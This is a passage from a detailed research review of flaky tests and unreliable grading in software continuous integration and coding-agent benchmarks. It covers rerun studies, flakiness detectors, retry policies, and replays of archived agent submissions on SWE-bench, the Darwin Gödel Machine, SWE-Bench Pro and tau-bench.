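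The distance is 0 if two tests always fail together and 1 if they never do. If one test fails in three runs and another fails in those three and two others, the distance is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. An algorithm then grouped tests that were close together, and the researchers accepted the groups only in projects where the groups were clearly separated.

Of 810 flaky tests, 606 (75%) belonged to a group, and the average group had 13.5 members. Only 10 of the 22 projects with flaky tests had any groups. In Alluxio, a data storage system, 113 of the 116 flaky tests formed one group.

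Two login tests in Apache Ambari, a tool for managing computer clusters, failed in the same eight runs out of 10,000, each time because of a refused connection. If the tests had failed independently at that rate, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.006. Four researchers read the error messages for all 45 groups of flaky tests and attributed 25 groups to network problems and 14 to an outside service or library. In one project, a group of tests looked flaky because the build did not always install the same version of Spring, a Java framework, so the environment changed between runs.

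When flaky tests fail together, a grader rejects fewer correct patches than one would expect from the number of flaky tests. For example, if 13 tests each fail in eight runs out of 10,000, about 1% of suite runs contain a false failure when the tests fail independently, but only 0.08% do when they always fail together. However, many tests then fail at once, which looks more like a broken patch.

### Predicting flakiness from a test's code

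Because reruns take a lot of computing time, many researchers have trained models to recognise flaky tests from their source code, and some have reported near-perfect results. Gültekin and colleagues reproduced three of these detectors and found that much of the detectors' success came from shortcuts. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged tests that are flaky with the share of flaky tests that are flagged, and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

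In its original publication, the flaky-test detector Flakify scored 0.94 on the IDoFT dataset, averaged over flaky and stable tests. The usual procedure splits the data into ten parts and tests a new model on each part after training it on the other nine. Flakify's code kept using the same model, so in later rounds the model had already trained on the tests used to grade it. Correcting this mistake lowered the score to 0.88. When Gültekin and colleagues also kept each project's tests entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, the score fell to 0.80, the same as labelling every test flaky.

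A model could also take a shortcut by learning to recognise signs of repair, because most of IDoFT's stable examples were repaired versions of its flaky tests. In one project, data preparation had also emptied the bodies of 32 of the 35 stable training examples and none of the 36 flaky ones, so a model could identify most stable tests just by checking whether they were empty.

Gültekin and colleagues then built a fairer data set. They kept 1,319 flaky tests that developers had confirmed, and for stable examples they used 53,149 tests that gave the same result in all 500 runs. When two models were trained on some projects and tested on others, one detected 2% of the flaky tests and the other 12%. Their F1 scores for flaky tests were 0.035 and 0.070, close to the 0.054 from flagging every test as flaky. When tests from the same project could appear in both training and testing, the first model's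 score rose to 0.746, apparently because it had learned what flaky tests look like in particular projects.

Parry and colleagues' attempt to predict which flaky tests fail together has a similar limit, because they trained and tested their best model within each project. It explained an average of 74% of the variation in the distances, mainly from the tests' names and locations in the project.

Gültekin and colleagues conclude that flakiness arises from how a test interacts with the program and the machine, so it is not a fixed property of the test's code. Yet some causes are visible in code. On another collection, FlakeBench, the same two models found 261 of 263 flaky tests in unfamiliar projects. FlakeBench includes only tests whose cause, such as an unordered collection or an asynchronous wait, its curators could recognise from the developers' repair.

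The detectors also used a small language model, CodeBERT, which has 125 million parameters, and read only the test itself. Earlier research had found that GPT-4o and two other large models did little better than guessing from the same information, but those models are also dated. The experiments don't show how well a current agent would do if it could read the whole project and run it.

To study what evidence a diagnosis needs, Gültekin and colleagues collected 86 tests of complete web applications that had passed and failed on the same version of the code. One researcher could name a cause for 42% of them from the test code and the log. One test had failed 44 times and passed three times while waiting for live token prices. The researcher marked unclear causes as unknown instead of guessing, so a more thorough investigation might explain more of the failures.

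### Tests written by agents and language models

Agents write tests as well as patches, and those tests may later check other work. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared 179,732 Python test files from agents' proposed changes with 24,941 from people's. A program scanned each file for calls that often cause flakiness, such as fixed delays, random numbers, the current time, and access to files or the network. The "candidate rate" was 0.435 for agents and 0.301 for people. Agents' tests used random or time-dependent functions and accessed files more often, while people's tests used fixed delays slightly more often.

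These are rates of candidates, not of confirmed flaky tests. The plan was to run 1,000 candidates from each group 100 times, but the published results contain no confirmed rates. The candidate rate also seems to be the average number of suspicious calls per file rather than the share of files with one. For agents, the four types of call appeared in 1.3%, 5.2%, 4.6% and 0.2% of cases, only about 11% in total.

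A suspicious call can be harmless, for example when a test opens a file that never changes. The two groups of files may also differ in ways other than who wrote them. The scanner recognised assertions, the statements that check a result, in 16% of the agents' files and 7% of the people's. The comparison gives a reason to run agents' tests repeatedly, but it doesn't show that they are flakier than people's tests.

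Berndt and colleagues ran tests that language models, rather than agents, wrote in response to a single prompt. GPT-4o and Mistral Large each received existing test files from four database systems and wrote additional tests. The researchers ran each existing test 30 times and also ran the new tests repeatedly. The table shows the share of tests that were flaky, counting only passing tests among those the models wrote.

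| Database | Existing tests | GPT-4o's tests | Mistral's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP HANA | 0.07% | 0.30% | 0.34% |
| MySQL | 0.61% | 0.18% | 0.71% |
| SQLite | 0 | 0.003% | 0.01% |
| DuckDB | 0 | 0.07% | 0.05% |

The numbers behind these percentages are small. The models wrote 11 flaky tests for SAP HANA, nine of them for one file, where both models reused an existing function that increased a counter without resetting it. That function had already made existing tests flaky, so a single inherited fault explains most of the difference in the table's first row. For DuckDB, most of the flaky tests compared rows in a fixed order although their queries did not sort them. Such tests made up 72 of the 115 flaky tests in the whole experiment.

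Berndt and colleagues tested how readily models copy such faults by adding a check that fails at random half the time to the existing C++ tests. The models copied this check into about two-thirds of their new tests for SAP HANA and half of those for MySQL. SAP HANA's source code is private, and the researchers suspect the models relied more on the example there because they had not seen the project in training. An agent in a codebase with flaky tests may spread them in the same way. Unlike these models, it can run its new tests before submitting them, but a few runs would miss most flaky tests that fail rarely.

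### What reruns on unchanged code leave open

Even long experiments miss rare failures. The 500 runs that Gültekin and colleagues used would have a 99.3% chance of exposing a test that fails 1% of the time, but only a 39% chance of exposing one that fails 0.1% of the time. A failure rate of 0.1% is still high enough to matter in a large suite. Thousands of runs on one type of machine can also miss a test that fails only on another. In addition, researchers can rerun only projects they can build, which tends to exclude large, slow systems.

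Rerunning a test on unchanged code also doesn't show whether the test or the program is at fault. Among the flaky-test repairs that Luo and colleagues studied, about a quarter changed the program, and 94% of those changes fixed a real bug in it.

These experiments also cannot measure how often flaky tests cause correct patches to fail, since almost all of them ran code that people had written and already accepted. As a rough estimate, if the 52 tests of a median SWE-bench task were flaky when run in a fixed order as often as Gruber and colleagues' Python tests, about 5.5% of tasks would contain such a test. If each of those tests failed in 2% of its runs, a single grading run would reject about one correct patch in 900. But SWE-bench's projects are larger than most of those Python packages, graders often run many containers at once, and a patch can change the timing or order of the tests.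 The true rate could be several times higher or lower, and measuring it requires rerunning the agents' patches.

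## Flaky failures in the test logs of companies and open-source projects

Companies can find flaky tests in the results of their everyday testing, without running special experiments. These results cover large systems that researchers could not easily rebuild, and they show what developers do when a test fails. But the code being tested keeps changing, which makes flaky failures harder to tell from real ones.

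### What continuous integration records

Continuous integration automatically checks every proposed change, often running the tests both before and after the change enters the main codebase. The log records the code version, time, output and result of each run. If a test fails and then passes on the same version, the log contains evidence of flakiness.

GitHub Actions, the leading service of this kind, divides a build into jobs, such as compiling the code or running the tests, and gives each job its own virtual machine. Developers can rerun a build or a single job within 30 days, and the service numbers each attempt.

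Google's developers submit changes too quickly for the company to test each one separately. *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Gao and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that ran 150 million tests a day while developers submitted about one change per second. It tested changes in batches, roughly every 45 minutes at busy times, and selected the tests that depended on a changed file. When a test failed, engineers still had to find out which change was responsible, but flaky failures were not caused by any change.

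### How often tests and failures are flaky

In *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, Micco (2016) reported that 1.5% of Google's test runs gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of its tests had some flakiness. Engineers introduced flakiness about as fast as they removed it, so the rate stayed the same.

Other counts from Google are much lower. Memon and colleagues examined 5.56 million test targets, each containing one or more tests, over a month in early 2016. They found that 115,160 targets both passed and failed, and that 46,694 of those were flaky, or 0.8% of all targets. In 2017, Google counted about 63,000 tests that had a flaky run in a single week, less than 2% of the total. These figures don't necessarily contradict the 16%, because fewer flaky tests show up in a week or a month than over a longer period, and because Memon and colleagues counted targets rather than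 individual tests.

The share of failures that are flaky also depends on what one counts. *De-flake Your Tests* (Ziftci and Cavalcanti, 2020) puts it at 4.56% for Google, about 5% for Microsoft and 13% for projects on Travis CI, another testing service. Yet Micco found that 84% of changes from pass to fail at Google involved a flaky test. A broken test fails on every run until someone repairs it, but it changes from pass to fail only once. New failures are therefore much more likely to be flaky than failures in general. Some of the 84% may have been real breakages in tests that were also flaky.

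### Flaky builds on GitHub and in OpenStack

Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, collected about 4.9 million builds of 1,960 Java projects between September 2023 and August 2024. They report that 3.2% of builds were rerun and that 67.73% of rerun builds were flaky, but the second percentage excludes about two-thirds of the 155,488 reruns, which happened only because a maintainer had to approve a build before it could start. Developers chose to rerun the other 52,610 builds, about 1.1% of the total, and 35,634 of these were flaky. Demonstrably flaky builds therefore made up 0.7% of all builds, and just over half the projects had at least one.

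Flaky tests accounted for 65% of the failures in these builds, network problems for 16% and trouble fetching dependencies for 6%. Another 5% came from settings outside the project's version-controlled files. Ge and Zhang examined 35 of these cases and found that 16 had failed because of a project policy, such as a rule that every change needs a label. The build passed once someone added the label, so the failure was closer to environment drift than to a random failure.

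Most flaky builds changed their result on the first rerun, but 29% needed more than one, and a few needed as many as 20. The median wait for a final result was two hours for builds that developers reran and two minutes for the others.

Flakiness can also spread between projects that share tests. OpenStack is a cloud computing platform made up of hundreds of such projects. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Project Flakiness*, found 29,911 flaky builds among 139,768 OpenStack build reports from June 2023 to June 2024. Flakiness that crossed project boundaries affected 55% of the projects using OpenStack's main testing service. One test of a storage volume was flaky in 16 projects, possibly because of a change in Libvirt, an outside library for managing virtual machines. Another 1,105 tests were flaky in some projects and stable in others, most often because of race conditions in the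 testing process.

### Retrying, quarantining and ignoring

Developers commonly deal with flaky failures by retrying the test, quarantining it or ignoring the result. All three reduce false rejections but increase false acceptances, and each lets through different faults.

Automatic retries let intermittent faults through. Google allowed developers to mark a test as flaky, which meant it reported a failure only after failing three times in a row. The chat-server patch that crashes on one start in three would fail all three runs only once in 27 times. A permanent fault still fails every run but takes longer to find. In Micco's example, a 15-minute test needs 45 minutes to report a real breakage. Marking tests as flaky also encouraged developers to neglect them until they began failing three times in a row.

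Quarantine removes a test from the set that can block a change. One of Google's tools automatically quarantined tests that became too flaky and filed bug reports so that developers would fix them. A quarantined test no longer causes false rejections, but even a permanent fault can get through if no other test catches it.

Whoever reads the log, which may be a coding agent, decides whether to ignore a failure, and a fault gets through when that reader wrongly dismisses it. Micco reports that Google developers sometimes dismissed a failure as flaky and later discovered that their code had caused it. Frequent false alarms make this mistake more likely.

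### Real faults caught by flaky tests

The main objection to quarantining and ignoring flaky tests is that they also catch real faults. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) studied 10,000 consecutive builds of the Chromium web browser from March to December 2022. Chromium's system retries a failed test up to five times. If any retry passes, the system labels the test flaky in that build and doesn't let it block the build. If all six runs fail, the build fails, and the study treated this as evidence of a real fault.

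By this measure, 2,343 tests revealed a fault in at least one build, and 897 of them (38%) were flaky in another. In 1,766 of the 2,415 builds with a fault (73%), every test that revealed a fault had been flaky in some other build. If Chromium had discarded every test that had ever been flaky, no test would have blocked those builds.

Haben and colleagues also trained a model to recognise flaky tests from the words in their code. When they applied it to failures in the last 2,000 builds, 99.2% of the failures it labelled flaky were flaky. But about 99% of all the failures were flaky, so labelling every failure flaky would have done almost as well. The model also labelled 76% of the fault-revealing failures as flaky. A second model, trained on individual failures instead of tests, reduced this to 20%, but it labelled about 19,000 flaky failures as fault-revealing, compared with 2,435 for the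 first. Chromium used neither model to decide which builds to block.

The 38% may overstate how often flaky tests catch real faults, because six failures in a row don't prove the code is wrong. A test that fails half its runs will fail all six in about one build in 64. The researchers would then count it as both flaky and fault-revealing. They acknowledge that more reruns might have shown some of their fault-revealing tests to be flaky.

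Chromium's retries also weren't equivalent to independent runs. About 9.5% of flaky tests had been flaky in all 35 preceding builds. If the runs had been independent, a test would have had at most a 58% chance of failing at first and then passing within five retries, so 35 such results in a row would be practically impossible. The first run and the retries must have differed, perhaps in how busy the machine was or which other tests were running.

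These findings are stronger evidence against discarding flaky tests than against retrying them. The faults that Haben and colleagues counted made tests fail on every retry, so Chromium's retry policy did not hide them.

### The cost argument for retries

Retries are popular because computing time is usually much cheaper than developers' time. Leinen, Elsner and colleagues (2024), in *Cost of Flaky Tests in Continuous Integration*, studied a product with about a million lines of code and 30 developers at the software company CQSE. Developers spent at least 2.5% of their time on flaky tests: 1.1% investigating failures, 1.3% repairing tests and 0.1% building tools to track flaky tests.

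An automatic rerun of one test cost 0.02 cents. Investigating a failed build took a developer 2 minutes and 16 seconds on average, which comes to $5.67 at an assumed rate of $150 an hour. Reruns cost a total of $3 a month, and investigations cost more than $2,500.

The median failure rate among tests that had ever been flaky was only 0.02%, but the suite contained about 1,100 user-interface tests, and in 52% of builds at least one test failed and then passed on its retry. Assuming independent failures, Leinen and colleagues calculated that one retry would reduce the share of builds stopped by false failures from 67% to 3.4%, and a second retry would reduce it to 0.2%. The observed 52% is lower than the calculated 67%, as would be expected if flaky tests tend to fail together. CQSE later raised its limit from one retry to five.

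Reruns use more computing resources at larger companies. Micco reports in *Advances in Continuous Integration Testing @Google*, a set of slides from about 2017, that Google spent between 2% and 16% of its computing resources on rerunning flaky tests. Gültekin and colleagues cite a figure of 500 computing hours a day for one branch of the database SAP HANA.

Repairing the tests can also take a lot of time. The median repair at CQSE took just under two hours in 2022. Eight of 19 developers surveyed for *FlakyGuard* (2025), a system that repairs flaky tests automatically, estimated that it saved them at least a day per test. The CQSE figure is probably more reliable than these estimates because it comes from logged working hours.

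The cost argument is incomplete because Leinen and colleagues left out the cost of bugs that retries let through. CQSE's developers didn't consider such bugs a relevant problem, but 25% of the repairs to flaky tests changed the product itself, which suggests that some flaky failures came from real faults. If a bug that an investigation would have caught costs $5,670 more to fix after release, retries would lose money if they hid more than one such bug for every 1,000 investigations they saved. CQSE reduces this risk by logging every flaky failure and reviewing the most frequent ones each week.

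### Treating every test as flaky

Mark Harman and Peter O'Hearn proposed in 2018 that engineers should assume every test is flaky and report probabilities instead of sorting tests into flaky and reliable ones. Facebook's *Probabilistic Flakiness* (2020) describes a score that rests on the same assumption. The company, now called Meta, had used it since mid-2018. It works as follows:

1. A test can fail because of the code, because of outside services and settings, or because of chance events such as a race between threads. The score measures only the effect of chance.
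2. The model says that a test is in a bad state when the code or the outside services make it fail on every attempt. Otherwise it is in a good state and fails only by chance.
3. Retries follow quickly and use the same settings, so the model assumes that the state stays the same between attempts.
4. Let b be the probability of a bad state and f the probability of failure in a good state. With one retry after a failure, there are three possible outcomes, which the table shows.
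5. Bayes' theorem then works backwards from a test's recent results to the plausible values of b and f. The score is f.

| Outcome | Probability | If b = 2% and f = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Passes at once | (1 − b)(1 − f) | 88.2% |
| Fails, then passes | (1 − b) × f × (1 − f) | 8.8% |
| Fails twice | b + (1 − b) × f² | 3.0% |

In this example, a third of the double failures happen by chance. A reliable test that detects a broken program keeps a score near zero however often it fails, because its retries fail too. The calculation uses results that continuous integration already produces, so it needs no extra test runs.

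Facebook alerts a test's owners when its flakiness score rises and stops using the test on new changes if they don't repair it. Even the simplest possible test has some flakiness, so further repairs are pointless once a test's score reaches that minimum. The minimum was well below 1% for unit tests, which check small pieces of code, but reached 10% in some systems for testing whole applications.

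One weakness of the definition is that it treats any failure that a retry could overturn as flakiness, even if the program caused it. A server that crashes on one start in three would raise its test's flakiness score instead of counting as broken. Facebook chose this definition because engineers tend to trust a pass and retry a failure, though it admits it has no good theoretical explanation for the habit.

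Gültekin and colleagues suggest estimating the probability of failure for each environment, including the machine, operating system and network. The number of reruns would then depend on that probability and on the relative harm of blocking a good change and releasing a bad one. They also want tools for determining whether a particular failure is flaky, so that developers don't have to discard all of a flaky test's results.

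### Why graders need a different policy

Company retry policies rely on everyone involved wanting working code. A developer gains little from a lucky pass, because the team has to deal with the bug later. Leinen and colleagues defend rerunning only failures, arguing that the same tests will run many more times on later changes, which gives a missed fault more chances to appear. They add that developers consider false alarms worse than missed bugs.

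A grader usually gives an agent's submission one verdict, with no later runs to correct it. If passing earns a reward, a lucky pass earns the agent as much as a correct patch. Retrying only the failures doesn't make correct work more likely to fail, but it gives wrong work more chances to pass.

Submissions to a grader are also more likely to be wrong than code changes at a company. Micco reports that 96% of changes at Google did not alter any test's result. In the earlier five-run example of the any-pass rule, only 30% of submissions were correct, and most of the accepted work was wrong. If 96% of submissions were correct, less than 3% of the accepted work would be wrong. The same retry policy can therefore work well for a company and badly for a benchmark.

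A grader can avoid favouring lucky passes by rerunning passes as well as failures, and this need not be expensive. At CQSE's prices, running every user-interface test a second time would have cost about $400 a month, less than a sixth of what the company spent investigating failures.

### What logs leave out

Neither a test log nor a rerun on unchanged code shows whether the program or the test was at fault, and finding out often requires more detailed records. Haben and colleagues describe RootFinder, a tool from a 2019 study of flaky tests at Microsoft by Lam, Godefroid and colleagues. RootFinder helps engineers find the cause by comparing the logs and timing of passing and failing runs.

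OpenStack keeps some of its test logs for a month or less, so Xiao and colleagues had to collect data every day for a year.

The largest gap is the tests that nobody reran. About 99% of the builds in the GitHub study ran only once, apart from approvals. If a developer changed the code after a flaky failure, the log would look the same as if the original code had been wrong. Developers also tend to rerun failures they suspect are flaky, so the 68% flaky rate among rerun builds doesn't apply to failures in general.

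Ge and Zhang reran failed jobs up to ten times, stopping at the first pass, and found 83 flaky jobs that the developers' own reruns had not revealed. They then examined 50 of the jobs that had failed all ten reruns and judged four to be flaky as well. Neither they nor Chromium's system reran jobs that had passed. These records can therefore help to estimate false rejections, but are of very little use for estimating how often faulty code passes by luck.

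## Replays of solutions that agents had already submitted

Researchers can measure a grader's errors directly by regrading an agent's work exactly as the agent submitted it. Unlike experiments on unchanged projects, these replays include patches that no developer has reviewed. They can reveal verdicts that vary from one rerun to the next, as well as reruns that agree with one another but not with the original verdict.

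### Flaky tests in SWE-bench Lite

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found flaky verdicts while studying how many more problems a model solves when it gets more attempts. They had DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct make 250 attempts at each of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite and counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed. The share solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250.

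When the same patches were graded repeatedly, 34 of the 300 problems (11.3%) had inconsistent verdicts. For 30 of the 34, even the reference patch sometimes failed. Twenty-five of the 34 came from Django, a framework for building websites.

For the other four problems, only the model's patches gave mixed results. Two of these problems involve Python sets, whose items have no fixed order. The reference patch puts the items in order and passes every time. Some of the model's patches don't, so they pass only when the items come out in the order the test expects. If a set has three items and every order is equally likely, such a patch passes one run in six. Running the reference patch many times would never reveal this kind of flakiness, because it comes from the submitted patch.

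The lucky passes are false acceptances if users of the software need a fixed order, because the patch is then wrong. If they don't, the patch is correct and the test wrongly rejects it five times in six.

For the flaky problems, Brown and colleagues ran the tests 11 times on each patch and took the majority verdict. Under this rule, a patch that passes one run in six would be accepted only 0.5% of the time. But if all 250 attempts at a problem produced such patches, the chance of accepting at least one would still be 68%. The experiment's main trend was the same when the researchers removed all 34 flaky problems.

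Another problem, from the astronomy library Astropy, was flaky only on some machines. SWE-bench's developers could reproduce the flakiness, but Brown and colleagues could not. They suspected that the container images contained different versions of unpinned packages.

### Replaying the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive

Ding and colleagues replayed part of the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-improving system described earlier. The archive contains 245 agent versions and 6,006 evaluations, each a verdict on one version's patch for one task. It covers the full system and two reduced variants, one without self-improvement and one without open-ended exploration. They wanted to know whether unstable verdicts could have changed which agent version came out best or how the three variants ranked. They fixed their analysis in advance and predicted that neither would change.

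They proceeded as follows:

1. They regraded the archived logs of all 6,006 evaluations with the original grading code. The verdicts matched in all but seven cases.
2. They selected 1,929 evaluations to run again, covering the 15 agent versions that mattered most for the two decisions.
3. They reconstructed each patch as the original grader had run it. The Darwin Gödel Machine deleted an agent's changes to test files before grading, so running the stored patches as they were would have tested different code.
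4. They ran each evaluation six times in fresh containers without network access, three times with four processor cores and three times with a quarter of one core.

None of the 11,574 runs timed out or ran out of memory. With four cores, only two of the 1,929 evaluations gave mixed verdicts, both on the same task from Sphinx, a documentation generator. The majority verdict changed only for those two when the researchers cut processor capacity to a sixteenth.

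This figure is close to the earlier rough estimate, from ordinary Python tests, that a single run would wrongly reject about one correct patch in 900. But the two figures measure different things, and two cases are too few for a precise rate. If the evaluations were independent, the true share with detectable instability could be as high as 0.33%. Three runs also miss most rare failures. An evaluation that fails 5% of its runs has a 14% chance of giving mixed verdicts in three, so if both observed cases were of that kind, there could be about 14 such evaluations in total.

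### Reruns that agree with each other but not with the archive

Reruns differed from the archived verdict more than ten times as often as they differed from each other. In 23 evaluations, all six reruns gave the opposite of the archived verdict.

| Tasks | Evaluations | Archived verdict | All six reruns | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Astropy task | 7 | Fail | Pass | The benchmark dropped a required test |
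| Two Sphinx tasks | 9 | Pass | Fail | The tests fetch a web page, and the replay had no network |
| One Django task | 7 | Fail | Pass | Unknown |

The Astropy disagreements come from a difference between two copies of SWE-bench Verified, not from running the code. In August 2026, the maintainers of one copy removed a faulty entry from this task's PASS_TO_PASS list. The copy that the Darwin Gödel Machine's software downloads still has the old list, so the same log gives a pass or a fail depending on which copy the grader loads.

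The Sphinx disagreements arose because the replay was designed to run without network access, which the original runs had. The disagreements are therefore not evidence that the archived passes were wrong.

### A second machine and rebuilt images

One of the researchers then repeated all 11,574 runs on another machine. The seven Django evaluations, which had passed all 42 runs on the first machine, failed all 42 on the second, with database errors that matched those in the archived logs. The patches, the code versions and the exit codes recorded for applying and testing the patches were the same on both machines, and the researchers did not find the cause.

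The six reruns on the first machine therefore made the archived verdict look outdated or mistaken, while six reruns on the second machine would have confirmed it. More runs on either machine would only have made a tester more confident in that machine's result. Ding and colleagues don't say which verdict is right.

Apart from this task, the machines' results agreed closely. Only 59 of the 11,574 pairs of runs gave different verdicts, and 42 of those came from the seven Django evaluations. Most of the other 17 came from timing-dependent tests of when stored data expires and from the Sphinx task that had already proved unstable.

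SWE-bench's maintainers had meanwhile rebuilt the container images for all 200 tasks. Ding and colleagues ran the 1,929 evaluations three times each in the new images and compared the majority verdicts with those from the old images on the same machine. Sixteen verdicts (0.83%) changed: eight on Astropy, seven on Django and one on Sphinx.

The eight Astropy patches failed every run in the old images and passed every run in the new ones. The old images contained version 7.4.0 of pytest, the program that runs the tests, and their logs show errors in the test suite. The new images contained the older version 7.1.2. The researchers did not test the pytest change separately from other changes, so they cannot say that pytest caused the failures. If it did, the unchanging old images had preserved a fault, and the grader had consistently rejected these patches for a reason unrelated to them.

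A scan of the logs suggests that such cases could be more common. Depending on the criteria, it flagged between 150 and 189 of the 1,929 evaluations in which the tests might not have run properly in any of three runs. The scan matches text patterns and also flagged some test suites that had finished, so a flag does not confirm a failure. A patch that breaks the whole program can also leave such a log, in which case the rejection is correct.

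The updated grading software, SWE-bench 5.0.2, could not read any of the 6,006 archived logs because it looks for markers around the test output that the older software did not write. Once the researchers added the markers, all the verdicts matched.

### Why the best agent and the ranking did not change

The best agent version and the ranking of the three variants stayed the same in every comparison, even when Ding and colleagues applied all 23 disagreements at once. One reason is that the original margins were large. The best version had solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87, so a tie would have required at least 13 verdicts to change. The two unstable evaluations could narrow the lead only to 12.

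The ranking of the variants was less secure. The best agent from the full system solved 50% of its tasks, compared with 39% (23 of 59) for the variant without self-improvement and 23% (14 of 60) for the one without open-ended exploration. Seven more passes would have put the best agent without self-improvement ahead of the full system. The replay changed 23 verdicts, but none were for that variant. Twenty-two were for the full system's agents, and the gains and losses cancelled out for the best version and the runner-up. The ranking therefore held partly because of which agents' verdicts happened to change.

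Both decisions also come at the end of a long search, which the replay left unchanged. According to the published code, a new agent version had to solve four of its first ten tasks before the system tested it on more. One wrong verdict could therefore eliminate a version with exactly four successes, along with any descendants it might have had. In the archive, 38 of 89 versions had fewer successes than the published rule requires, so the system must have used a different rule for at least part of its run. As a result, the researchers could not reconstruct the decisions made during the search.

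A few wrong verdicts did not change the outcome here because the comparison had a 13-task lead, but leaderboard positions can be much closer. Among the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, the first two are tied at 396 tasks and the third is two tasks behind.

### Grading without a network

Cutting off the network during grading prevents an agent's code from downloading the official fix and stops changes on outside servers from altering the verdict. It is also a step towards a hermetic build, which can use only its declared inputs. But a correct patch may need a package missing from the grader's image. Ding and colleagues tested how often SWE-Bench Pro's optional offline mode rejects such patches.

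The study drew 120 tasks at random and collected 312 patches that the official grader had accepted. Each patch ran three times in each of three set-ups. The first imitated normal network access by supplying every package the patch asked for. The second, the offline mode, supplied nothing beyond the image. The third was a repaired offline mode that added the patch's own packages. A rejection counted against the offline mode only if the patch passed every run in the other two set-ups.

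The researchers could evaluate 281 of the patches, and the offline mode rejected none of them. For 222 of these, however, the three set-ups were identical, because the patches were in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript and needed no extra packages during grading. Only the other 59 patches tested the offline mode. They were in the programming language Go, whose tools can download missing packages while building a program. By the earlier calculation, zero rejections among 59 patches is compatible with a rejection rate of up to 4.95%, so the result does not rule out a rate of 3%, the researchers' threshold. The researchers could not evaluate another 13 Go patches. If the offline mode had rejected all 13, the upper limit would be 27%.

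Patches that the official grader had failed gave less consistent results when replayed. The researchers replayed 112 of them as a control, and nine (8%) passed every run in every set-up. The grader may have wrongly rejected these nine, although passing the tests does not prove a patch correct. Another patch passed only one run. Its three set-ups were identical, so the pass was probably due to flakiness.

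A follow-up experiment covered the remaining 63 Go tasks, 59 of which were eligible. The plan required the reference patch to pass all three of its normal runs on every eligible task. The patch for one task crashed in one run, so the experiment was inconclusive under the researchers' own rule. When there are many tasks, even rare flaky failures are likely to make an audit with such a strict rule inconclusive. If each of the 177 reference runs had only a 0.5% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be 59%.

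Two of the 146 accepted patches in the follow-up also failed one offline run each. Both failures came from the same crash that made the reference patch fail, in a part of the remote-access program Teleport that sends regular status signals. The crash also happened with all packages available, so the offline mode cannot be its only cause.

Across both experiments, the offline mode rejected even the reference patch on five of the 91 Go tasks. A benchmark builder would notice these cases because checking the reference patch is standard practice.

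### A package store built from the reference patch

The obvious repair is to put the packages that the reference patch needs into the image. LEGO-RL, the training system described earlier, does this for Go tasks. According to its documentation, if a correct fix upgrades a package to a version other than the one the reference patch uses, that version still cannot be downloaded.

Ding and colleagues rebuilt this package store for 11 tasks, chosen because the reference patch changes a package version. The reference patch had failed on eight of them in offline mode alone, but it passed on all 11 with the store in place, so the grader was sound by the usual check.

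The researchers then tried 15 other patches that the official grader had accepted. Six of them, from four models, failed every run until the researchers added the packages those patches required, and then passed every run. On one task, from the software Flipt, three models had each added a package for comparing version numbers, in a version that the reference patch did not use. Their patches could not be built, and the grader recorded the same result as for a wrong fix.

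The result of 6 out of 15 shows that this can happen but not how often, because the researchers picked tasks where it was likely. The random sample contained one task of this type and the follow-up four, and no accepted patch failed there because of the store. Still, the error is more harmful in training than a random failure, because it recurs on every run and penalises correct solutions for using different packages from the human developers. A model trained on such verdicts could learn to avoid adding packages at all.

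Supplying each patch's own packages after submission avoids the problem but creates another risk, because a later release of the project being repaired may contain the official fix. The researchers therefore excluded the project's own packages. They have not shown that this is enough to stop wrong patches from passing. Their safety check required that no failed patch pass only in the repaired set-up, and the flaky patch that passed once violated this requirement.

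### A database left in the wrong state

Replays can be used for more than patches. In tau-bench, an agent acts as a customer service worker, talks to a customer simulated by a language model, and changes records in a shop's or airline's database. The grader compares the final database with the one a reference solution would have produced, and checks that the agent told the customer certain facts.

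Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found that the grading function leaves the reference solution's data in the database. To work out the correct final state, the function resets the database and carries out the reference solution's actions in it. The verdict it then returns is right, and the benchmark's own runner is unaffected because it uses the verdict from that first call and doesn't read the database again. Chen's software, however, scored each session separately after it had ended. By then the database already contained the reference solution, so every agent passed the database check, even one that had changed nothing and only said goodbye.

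Chen had run 4,320 sessions this way, with four agents on 30 retail tasks. Chen could not repeat them, because the models' provider offered neither fixed versions nor a way to control their randomness. But the logs contained every action, so Chen replayed the actions in a clean database and compared the result with the correct state. All 33,402 database responses matched the originals exactly. The 137 sessions that had stopped at the step limit, which the error could not have affected, kept their original verdicts.

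Database passes fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. All 1,244 changed verdicts went from pass to fail, so 31% of the original successes were false acceptances. The table shows the effect on each agent.

| Agent | Original success rate | After the replay |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
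| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

After the correction, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place to third. Its original lead of 0.3 points was too small to be meaningful, but it then trailed Qwen3.7-Plus by 8.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 15.6). The difference between the two leading Qwen models remained within the margin of error.

Rerunning the faulty scoring would not have helped, because it would have read the same wrong database each time. Chen recommends two tests for any grader of this kind, neither of which needs a language model. The first scores a finished session twice and requires the same verdict. The second checks that the database still holds the agent's data after the session ends.

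The case concerns one researcher's software and doesn't cast doubt on published tau-bench scores from the standard runner, but it shows that connecting a correct grading function to other software can produce far more wrong verdicts than flaky tests usually do. Correcting the scores required complete logs and a database that the researcher could reset. When Chen tried the same audit on a second benchmark, an outside program could not reconstruct the correct final state from the logs.

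### Replays with different tests

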